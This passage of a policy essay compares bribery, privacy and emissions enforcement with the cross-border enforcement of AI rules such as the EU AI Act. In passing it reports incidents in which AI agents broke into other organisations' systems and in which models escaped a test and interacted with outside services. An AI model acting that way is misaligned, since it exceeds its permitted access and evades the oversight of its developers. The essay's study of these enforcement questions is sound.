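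So the American complaint of 1977 was still partly true 45 years later. Most of America's rich competitors had passed the law that Washington wanted, but few enforced it much.

### The United States pauses

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered a general pause in enforcing the FCPA. Weiss (2025), in *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*, reports that he cited harm to "American economic competitiveness". He said the act "sounds good on paper but in practicality, it's a disaster", according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*. The complaint was the same as in the 1970s, but this time the government responded by pausing enforcement at home instead of asking other countries to adopt the rule. Pausing enforcement for this reason is hard to reconcile with Article 5.

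The pause was also an odd way to help American companies, because some of the largest FCPA penalties had fallen on their foreign rivals. The Justice Department partly addressed this in its guidelines of June 2025, which let enforcement resume. It gave priority to bribery that had cost identifiable American companies business, and to cases involving drug cartels or national security. It told prosecutors not to choose targets by nationality, but protecting American companies was now one of the main purposes of a law that had once restrained them for the good of other countries.

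In 2026 the law is in use again, though less than before. Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause and staffing cuts weakened American enforcement, but some prosecutions have continued. On 30 October a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). The case was old, since his employer had settled in 2012. On 16 November the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which punishes foreign officials who take bribes (WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026)).

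Other members have not followed the United States in pulling back. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that European countries intend to uphold the rules without American help, though with difficulty. The peer reviews have also continued. In July 2026 the OECD group praised Latvia's progress and found significant shortcomings in Slovakia (Boguslawski (2026), in *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do*).

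### What carries over to AI?

The leakage studies support company A's complaint. A rule that binds only some competitors can make bad behaviour more profitable for the rest, and the effect seems strongest where they compete for the same customers. Frontier developers sell similar products to much the same customers worldwide, so they may be especially exposed to this effect. The experience in Vietnam also suggests that A should ask whether B's government has ever punished anyone, because competitors learned much less from a signature on a treaty.

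The American law did, however, give Washington a reason to press for the convention and a standard to offer other countries. A government that binds its own AI developers first could use its rule the same way, if it is prepared to keep the rule while it negotiates. But American companies waited more than 21 years for the convention and another 11 for reviews that concentrated on enforcement. A delay like that would be a problem in AI, where Amodei thinks the leading American companies are only months apart.

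A lost contract is also easier to recover from than a lost technological lead. A company that loses an airport contract to a briber can bid for the next one. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a developer that falls behind while it runs safety tests may fall further and further behind. Fining its rival several years later, as Siemens was fined, would not close the gap.

Bribery should also be easier to detect than a skipped safety test. A bribe has a payer and a recipient, the money passes through banks, and losing bidders have a reason to complain. A developer that skips a test pays nobody and may have no victims until something goes wrong. Investigators still miss most bribery. Jensen and Malesky's estimate implies that around 1,400 of the 5,689 companies in their main sample had paid bribes, many probably small, to get started in Vietnam. That is more than four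 times as many companies as all the convention's members had criminally sanctioned in 25 years.

AI rules should be easier to enforce than bribery laws, for two reasons. There are only a few frontier developers, compared with thousands of exporters, so a regulator could examine each one closely. Governments may also have more reason to act. When a company bribes officials abroad, most of the harm falls on the foreign country while the profit comes home, which helps to explain why so many members prosecute nobody. A catastrophic AI accident could hurt the developer's own country as much as any other, so its government would have a selfish reason to enforce the rule if it believed in the danger.

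## How far can one jurisdiction reach a developer based abroad?

A government can apply its rule directly to foreign companies, as the United States did with Siemens, instead of waiting for their home governments to police them. The European Union has gone furthest in trying this with AI. It has few frontier developers of its own, so most of the companies its AI Act has to restrain are American or Chinese.

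### Which foreign developers does the AI Act cover?

The Act applies to foreign and European developers alike, but its duties depend on the model. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

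Developers that release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from some of the basic duties, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese commentary, therefore warns Chinese developers that open release will not exempt their most advanced models.

The same exception applies to the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. If it has reason to think its client is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the office a source of documents inside the EU and, occasionally, a warning. But the Act's fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models fall on providers, so the office can't collect them from the representative when the developer is out of reach.

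A developer might say that its open-weight model is not for Europe, but Europeans may download it anyway. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider instead of the developer. That company may not know how the developer trained the model, so it could find a provider's duties very hard to meet.

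### What can the Commission demand?

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers that the Commission gained on 2 August, with fines behind them:

- The AI Office can demand documents and information, such as test reports.
- If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access, including to source code if asked.
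- If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require changes. In the extreme case it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

Before ordering changes, the Commission can hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. EU competition cases often end the same way.

The 3% maximum fine also applies to withholding information or access, according to the text of the law in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer. Christoph instead gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for these offences.

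EU officials are not allowed to enter an office in San Francisco, but evaluating a model remotely partly makes up for this. According to the law firm Sorainen, procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July provide for access through APIs, which let one program use another over the internet. An official in Brussels can therefore test a model running in Texas, as long as the developer provides a connection.

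Until it gained new powers in August, the EU had to rely on developers' goodwill. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI offered access, while Anthropic refused to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to discuss its Mythos model. The invitation had reportedly come at short notice. By 10 September ENISA was testing models from both companies (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The new powers may have helped, though both companies also had recent security incidents to explain.

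Open-weight models are easier to examine because a regulator can download them without anyone's permission. Chang (2026) reports in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* that the EU is already doing so.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, which fits Mätzler's date (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

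Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission sent a second set of questions, about copyright, to more than 30 companies. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

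On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to the AFP report *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

Nobody has confirmed that a Chinese developer received an information request. A spokesman said the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), but those in Asia could be South Korean or Japanese. Cornelißen notes that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking informally to the AI Office, which makes a Chinese recipient more likely. It is also unclear which open-weight developers the Commission contacted. Meta and Mistral, which have both released open-weight models, did not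 immediately reply when Euractiv asked.

The AI Office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American companies with the most publicised incidents. Virkkunen disclosed in October that the requests concerned agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, including the Hugging Face case. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what they changed as a result. The Commission had announced no fine or restriction by early December.

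Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The main doubt, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the law reaches a model that escapes during testing. The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), says the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market, and that using its powers on unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation. Under the narrower reading, the EU could question a foreign developer about the model it sells in Europe but not about the more dangerous one it is still testing at home.

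Soares also says that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A missing report is one of the easiest breaches for a regulator to prove, but this one began before the Commission had the power to impose fines.

The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, roughly one for each company the Commission wrote to in August. A Commission official gave slightly different figures in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), saying that the whole office had 145 staff, with 38 on safety and 34 on compliance. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) describes another 38 people as a new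 team, but Soares's source said those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how long a case might take. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers in 2023, and fined the company €120 million two years later.

### What would a 3% fine deter?

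The Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds €500 million.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €40 billion | €50 million |
| 3% of turnover | €1.2 billion | €1.5 million |
| Maximum fine | €1.2 billion | €15 million |
| Expected penalty at a 20% chance of being caught and fined | €240 million | €3 million |

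The large developer sells about €110 million of services a day, so its expected penalty is a little more than two days' sales. That is more than enough to deter it from skipping tests that would cost €20 million. But suppose the tests would also delay a release by a month, and releasing a month before its rivals is worth €500 million in profit. A company that cared only about money would then skip the tests and risk the fine. The chance of punishment would have to be above 42% to deter it, and higher still if the Commission imposed less than the maximum fine.

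The small developer faces a fine of 30% of its annual turnover, which could close it down. But if investors think the developer will be worth billions once its next model is out, an expected €3 million is a minor business expense.

Turnover is a crude measure of what a developer stands to gain. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising. A state-funded laboratory that gives its models away might have almost no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million however dangerous its models were.

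### Why might losing the market matter more?

Say the large developer makes a fifth of its sales, €8 billion a year, in the EU and keeps 30% of that as profit. Exclusion would cost it €2.4 billion a year, twice the maximum fine, and customers who had moved to a rival might not come back after the exclusion ended.

Exclusion can also work faster than a fine. A company that challenges an EU fine in court can usually provide a bank guarantee and keep its money until the judges decide, which often takes years. An order to withdraw a model applies during the appeal unless a judge suspends it. Exclusion, unlike a fine, also frees up customers for careful competitors.

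Exclusion also harms European customers. A hospital or bank that has built its systems around a model would have to replace it, possibly at short notice, and would complain to its government. The Commission may therefore hesitate to use the power, and developers presumably know this. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but he pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another.

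Some of the displaced customers would probably move to models that are even harder to regulate. European companies are already adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and run on the customer's own machines. Huxiu cites Siemens, which is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software.

A developer can also leave a market before anyone forces it out. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU the versions of its Llama models that could interpret images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta lost something by doing so, but it did not change how it built the models for everyone else.

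### Clearview AI and the fines nobody collected

Clearview AI is a New York company that has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Its customers, mostly police forces, upload a picture of a stranger and get back matching photographs with links to where they appeared. European data protection law applies to foreign companies that monitor people in Europe, and five authorities have fined Clearview under that law or its British equivalent.

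| Authority | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if it did not comply |

The fines against Clearview come to more than €100 million, and there is no public sign that the company has paid any of them. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable" because the company had no office or customers in the EU.

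Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," and courts in most countries still follow that principle. A French company that wins a contract dispute in Paris can often ask an American court to help it collect, but a French regulator generally can't get the same help collecting a fine. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has a statute on enforcing foreign money judgments that expressly excludes fines and penalties.

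In Britain Clearview did appeal. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, reasoning that the case fell outside British data protection law because the company served only foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed, holding that the law can apply to a private foreign company that collects people's data so that its clients can monitor them, even if those clients are foreign governments. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal. More than three years after the fine, the regulator had established that it was entitled to act against Clearview but had not collected any of the money.

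Regulators and campaigners have looked for other ways to apply pressure. The Dutch authority said it was considering whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, partly in the hope that executives would have to worry about travelling to Europe. In 2021 Sweden took the simpler route of fining its own police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the service.

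Clearview is close to the worst case for a regulator, because it needs Europeans' photographs but doesn't need European customers, so it loses nothing if it is shut out of the European market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have subsidiaries in Dublin and many paying customers across Europe. EU treaty law makes the Commission's fines enforceable in every member state, so if one of these companies refused to pay, the Commission could pursue its money and property there. Developer B, which has no European assets and offers its model for free, would be in much the same position as Clearview.

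### What happened when Italy blocked DeepSeek?

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

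The chatbot had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people who had installed the app could keep using it, and many could still reach the website. Later that year, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app in Germany as illegal content, after DeepSeek declined to withdraw it. App stores are useful to regulators because Apple and Google have European assets to lose, even when an app's developer has none.

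The order could not affect downloaded copies of R1. This hardly matters to a privacy regulator, because a copy running in Milan sends no data to Hangzhou. But if the concern were that the model could help someone design a weapon, the downloaded copies would be the main problem, and an order against DeepSeek would come too late.

Governments may not know who has a copy of an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. It compares this with Huawei's network equipment, which carriers bought because it was cheap. Removing that equipment then took years and billions of dollars, even though routers are easier to see and harder to copy than model weights.

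A government can still regulate the companies on its territory that use such a model, much as Sweden did with its police. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, argues that even small states can do this well. Local courts can punish companies that adapt models for local customers without a foreign government's help, and those companies have an interest in seeing competitors follow the same rules. This works best for harms that arise when a business uses a model, such as bias in a hiring tool. It does little about a criminal running a model on a laptop, or about a model that escapes from a developer's laboratory abroad. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers can't deal with every risk and that only a handful of states are powerful enough to enforce their rules on foreign developers.

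DeepSeek later became more willing to comply with Italian law. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it could make things up. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. This suggests that a developer that at first denies a regulator's authority may cooperate once it has users to keep. But a clearer warning is easy to add, so the case doesn't show that DeepSeek would delay a model or open its laboratory to inspectors.

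### Do European rules spread by themselves?

The EU might not need to pursue developers abroad if they chose to follow its rules everywhere. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A company that wants access to a large, strict market has to meet that market's rules, and if making two versions of a product is expensive, it sells the strict version worldwide. Once it has paid to comply, it may lobby its own government to impose the same rules on domestic competitors. Data protection is the usual example, since many countries now have laws that resemble the EU's.

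Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the AI Act would spread like this, especially through large American technology companies. Developers' responses to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models give the prediction some support. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

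How far a rule's effects spread probably depends on what it regulates. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so if EU rules lead a developer to protect its model against theft, or to retrain it after a test, the change applies everywhere. But a developer can easily limit a filter, a label or a later release date to users in Europe. The rules that matter most for catastrophic risk often concern the model itself, so in principle the EU could have more influence over safety than over how chatbots treat customers elsewhere.

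In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat regulation as a repeated game. A government makes a local rule, and companies comply, leave, or move the regulated activity to a laxer country while still serving the first one. For Google Books, for example, Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allows "fair use", and showed the results to readers elsewhere. The first government can then extend its law to conduct abroad, but other governments will respond, some by offering companies weaker rules in exchange for jobs and taxes.

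Lancieri and colleagues think governments see too much at stake in AI to let a foreign jurisdiction set the rules. A country that accepted European limits on cookies gave up some advertising revenue, but one that accepted European limits on frontier models might believe it was giving up military and economic power. The researchers expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, and think some countries may even accept worse domestic models to strengthen their position against rivals.

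Governments' actions in 2026 mostly fit this prediction. When the EU announced an €890 million competition fine on Google, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. New York modelled its law for frontier developers on California's. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU is again seeking a global AI pact and pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It would have little need to do this if its rules were spreading on their own.

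Chinese developers are the harder test for the Brussels effect among companies. About 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026, but Huxiu found no Chinese model developer among them, although the computer maker Lenovo had signed. According to the commentary, the EU may examine Chinese developers case by case if they stay out, but those that commit to the European market may run into Beijing's restrictions on sending advanced models abroad. Not signing a voluntary code does not breach the Act, but it gives an American competitor little evidence about whether Chinese developers will comply.

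### What can a developer's home jurisdiction do?

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may fail, and it could take years. But California doesn't have the Commission's problem of reaching a company abroad, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A state court can order the company to hand over internal records, make its managers testify, and seize its assets if it refuses to pay a judgment. If the state wins, the court may also be able to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, including those it never sells in Europe.

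Clearview disregarded its European fines but settled when it was sued in the United States. American plaintiffs brought claims under an Illinois law on biometric data, and in 2022 the company agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the country. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people in the database a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million. The European fines added up to more than that.

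A home government's actions can also affect a developer's customers abroad. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and one of them, Fable 5, briefly went offline worldwide. The administration later reversed the controls. Huxiu attributes part of European companies' interest in Chinese models to this disruption, so sudden restrictions by a home government can drive foreign customers towards developers that neither the US nor the EU controls.

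California's suit gives an American developer such as Anthropic some assurance that OpenAI, a rival under the same courts, will be held to the rules, but much less assurance about DeepSeek. California could sue DeepSeek over harm to Californians, but if the company ignored the case, the state would have to try to collect a penalty in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based.

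## How can regulators in different countries act on the same case?

California can't collect a penalty in Hangzhou, but a Chinese authority could collect it on California's behalf. Regulators in other fields often help one another deal with foreign companies. Some only talk to each other, while others gather evidence or even collect fines for regulators abroad.

### From a phone call to a collected fine

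Informal contact is the weakest form of cooperation. Competition authorities founded the International Competition Network in 2001 so that officials could compare methods and get to know their counterparts. It isn't based on a treaty, and its members generally can't share a company's confidential documents unless the company agrees. Companies planning a merger often agree because they want every authority to decide quickly and consistently, but a company that has broken the rules has less reason to.

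Authorities usually need a legal agreement to share a company's confidential information without its consent. The EU and Switzerland have had one for competition cases since 2014. Each can give the other evidence from its files if both are investigating the same or related conduct.

A regulator can also ask a foreign counterpart to collect evidence that nobody has gathered yet. Members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, who regulate financial markets, have had a multilateral memorandum for such requests since 2002. If the American SEC suspects insider trading through an account in Singapore, it can ask Singapore's regulator to obtain the bank records. Singapore's regulator can't refuse merely because the conduct would be legal there. Before joining, each regulator must show that its own law lets it gather and share such evidence, and some countries had to change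 their laws to qualify. Members made 56 requests in 2003 and more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s. China's securities regulator signed the memorandum in 2007.

Regulators can also investigate together. After a breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe exposed data on nearly seven million people, the British and Canadian privacy regulators ran a joint investigation and announced their findings together in June 2025. Britain fined the company £2.31 million, but Canada's commissioner could not fine it because Canadian law doesn't give him that power.

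Countries can save effort by recognising one another's tests. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept safety data on a chemical from any other member if the laboratory followed agreed methods. Governments inspect the laboratories and review one another's inspection programmes. Countries must accept the data, but they can still reach different decisions about the chemical. Marwala, writing for the United Nations University, proposes going further with AI, so that a certificate issued under an accepted technical framework would count in every participating country. Developers would also keep "governance passports" recording how they trained and tested their models.

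In the strongest form of cooperation, one country collects another's fines. Under EU rules from 2005, a member state must generally collect a criminal fine of €70 or more for another member state if the offender lives or has property on its territory. The rules also cover fines on companies. The country that collects the money normally keeps it, which gives it a reason to help. No comparable system exists worldwide. IAPP (2025) reports that Guido Scorza, then a commissioner at Italy's data protection authority, blamed the lack of an international convention for his agency's failure to collect from Clearview AI.

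### How Volkswagen got caught

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean. American emissions limits were stricter, so it expected the American versions of European cars to do well in road tests. It paid a team at West Virginia University about $70,000 to run the tests.

The team fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. A BMW mostly kept within the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both Volkswagens passed when the team tested them in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

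California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began questioning Volkswagen in May 2014. The company blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California tested some of the updated cars and found that they still polluted far too much. The two agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it explained why. Nobody had fined the company yet, but it was about to lose access to the market. On 3 September 2015, it admitted that its software recognised official tests and cut emissions properly only during them.

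On 18 September 2015, the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, some 8.5 million of them in Europe. The public announcement was probably the most useful thing the Americans shared with other regulators, since even Germany's transport minister said he had learned of the cheating from the press.

Germany ordered a recall within a month, but cooperation between prosecutors was patchy. Volkswagen had hired the American law firm Jones Day to investigate the company, and the firm passed its findings to the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors in Munich, who were investigating Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, had to raid the firm's office there in 2017 to get its files. Each country then punished Volkswagen under its own law:

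| Country | Year | Main penalties | Cars covered | Roughly per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2016 | €5 million | 700,000 | €7 |
| United States | 2017 | $4.3 billion | 590,000 | $7,300 |
| Germany | 2018 | €1 billion | 10.7 million worldwide | €93 |
| Australia | 2019 | A$125 million | 57,000 | A$2,200 |
| Canada | 2020 | C$196.5 million | 128,000 | C$1,500 |

These figures leave out compensation, which widened the gap. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $10 billion buying back cars and compensating their American owners, but at first offered most Europeans only a software update.

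The Italian and German penalties also overlapped, because the German one covered cars sold in Italy. Volkswagen accepted and paid the German penalty while still appealing against the Italian one. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule against double punishment could therefore bar the Italian fine, even though Italy had acted first. The court said two countries can punish the same conduct, but only under conditions that include coordinating their proceedings. Volkswagen had accepted the much larger penalty, but another company might quickly accept a small fine in a friendly country to block a large one elsewhere in the EU.

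### Why had the home regulators missed it?

European law already banned this kind of software. Since 2011, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had been finding that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but officials mostly blamed an unrealistic laboratory test. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no authority in the EU had looked for cheating software before the American announcement. The EPA had more reason to be suspicious, because it had caught makers of truck engines using similar software in 1998. It still approved Volkswagen's diesels for about six years, and outsiders found the discrepancy.

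The European system also gave regulators reasons to be lenient. A carmaker could choose which member state approved its car, and all the others had to accept the approval. Authorities and laboratories earned fees from this work, so a strict one risked losing customers. Only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval. For Volkswagen, that was often an agency under Germany's transport ministry. Carmaking is a leading industry in Germany, and the state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of Volkswagen's votes. About half of new cars sold in western Europe were diesels, compared with very few of those sold in the United States, so American regulators could be strict without upsetting many voters or domestic manufacturers.

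When regulators recognise one another's tests, an honest company doesn't have to repeat the same test in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, but one regulator's mistake spreads to all of them. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car, so the approving authority's decision is no longer final.

AI could have the same problem if the only regulator able to examine a developer closely belongs to a government that wants the developer to win. Foreign regulators would then need a way to check that regulator's findings.

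### What happened when Ireland took the lead

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows what can go wrong when many regulators hand a case to one of them. Since 2018, a company operating across the EU has dealt mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment. This lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the authorities in the other countries concerned have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, a board of all the national authorities decides.

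The system spares companies contradictory orders from different regulators. But Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so their main privacy regulator is that of a small country that depends heavily on them for jobs and taxes. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The Irish regulator disputed this, partly because it had settled many complaints without a formal decision.

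The privacy group noyb complained about Facebook's use of personal data on 25 May 2018, the day the law took effect. In October 2021, the Irish authority sent its counterparts a draft decision in which it accepted Facebook's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for failing to explain its data use clearly. Other authorities objected, and the European board overruled Ireland on the legal argument. The final fine, at the end of 2022, was €210 million. The objections evidently worked, but the case had taken four years and seven months, and Meta then appealed.

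Ireland has since imposed much larger fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023. But the Irish Independent found in 2024 that the regulator had so far collected only a small fraction of its fines from the previous five years (IAPP).

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up these cases. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. It must also consult its counterparts earlier. Ireland took about 41 months to produce its Facebook draft, so the deadline would have saved at least 14 months. Noyb opposed the regulation, arguing that it made the procedure more complicated.

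The AI Act avoids this bottleneck for general-purpose models because the Commission supervises their providers itself. A worldwide lead-authority system would recreate the bottleneck on a larger scale. If each frontier developer answered mainly to its home regulator, the United States and China would together control most of the important cases.

### The network of AI institutes

An international network of government bodies works on AI, but mostly on how to measure models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "Safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according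 to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network has published three joint tests. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same standard tests, including school mathematics and reading comprehension. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the teams recorded choices such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers, and discussed how these choices affected the scores. These choices matter because two regulators can't agree that a model failed a test if they run it differently.

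The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. The United States took part in the first exercise, but the paper by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not list it among the nine participants in the third.

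Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when the network completed its first guidance on good practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the guidance should make evaluations by different testers easier to compare. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, recording results and drawing out a model's full abilities. Countries would need much of this before they could accept one another's AI tests, as they do with tests of chemicals.

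The network can't order a developer to do anything, and neither can most of its members' institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but note that it has no legal power to make companies share them. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, since it can demand access to a model.

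Events in September 2026 showed how much Britain's AI Security Institute depends on goodwill. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. An American official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The institute regained access after 17 days, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international safety work.

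### Can the AI Office share what it finds?

Under the AI Act clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, the Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary, provided a confidentiality arrangement between them guarantees adequate protection. But no published arrangement is known to cover the AI Office's confidential findings about a frontier developer.

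The closest may be the administrative arrangement that the Commission signed with Singapore in November 2024. It provides for joint testing and information exchange between the AI Office and Singapore's institute (Connected Automated Driving, *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety*, 2024), but the announcement doesn't mention confidential material. The EU also cooperates on AI with Japan, South Korea and Canada through digital partnerships. Its Trade and Technology Council with the United States is no longer active (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*, 2026), though the Commission said in April that it was discussing a replacement with Washington. A digital partnership with Britain, planned for 2027, could cover AI safety, but the two sides have not settled the details (Shepherd, *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals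 welcomed by industry stakeholders*, 2026).

Britain and Canada have agreed to go further. Under the partnership they renewed in October, they will share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels" and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The EU isn't a member, so its regulator, which has the strongest powers over frontier developers, may not see the most sensitive findings.

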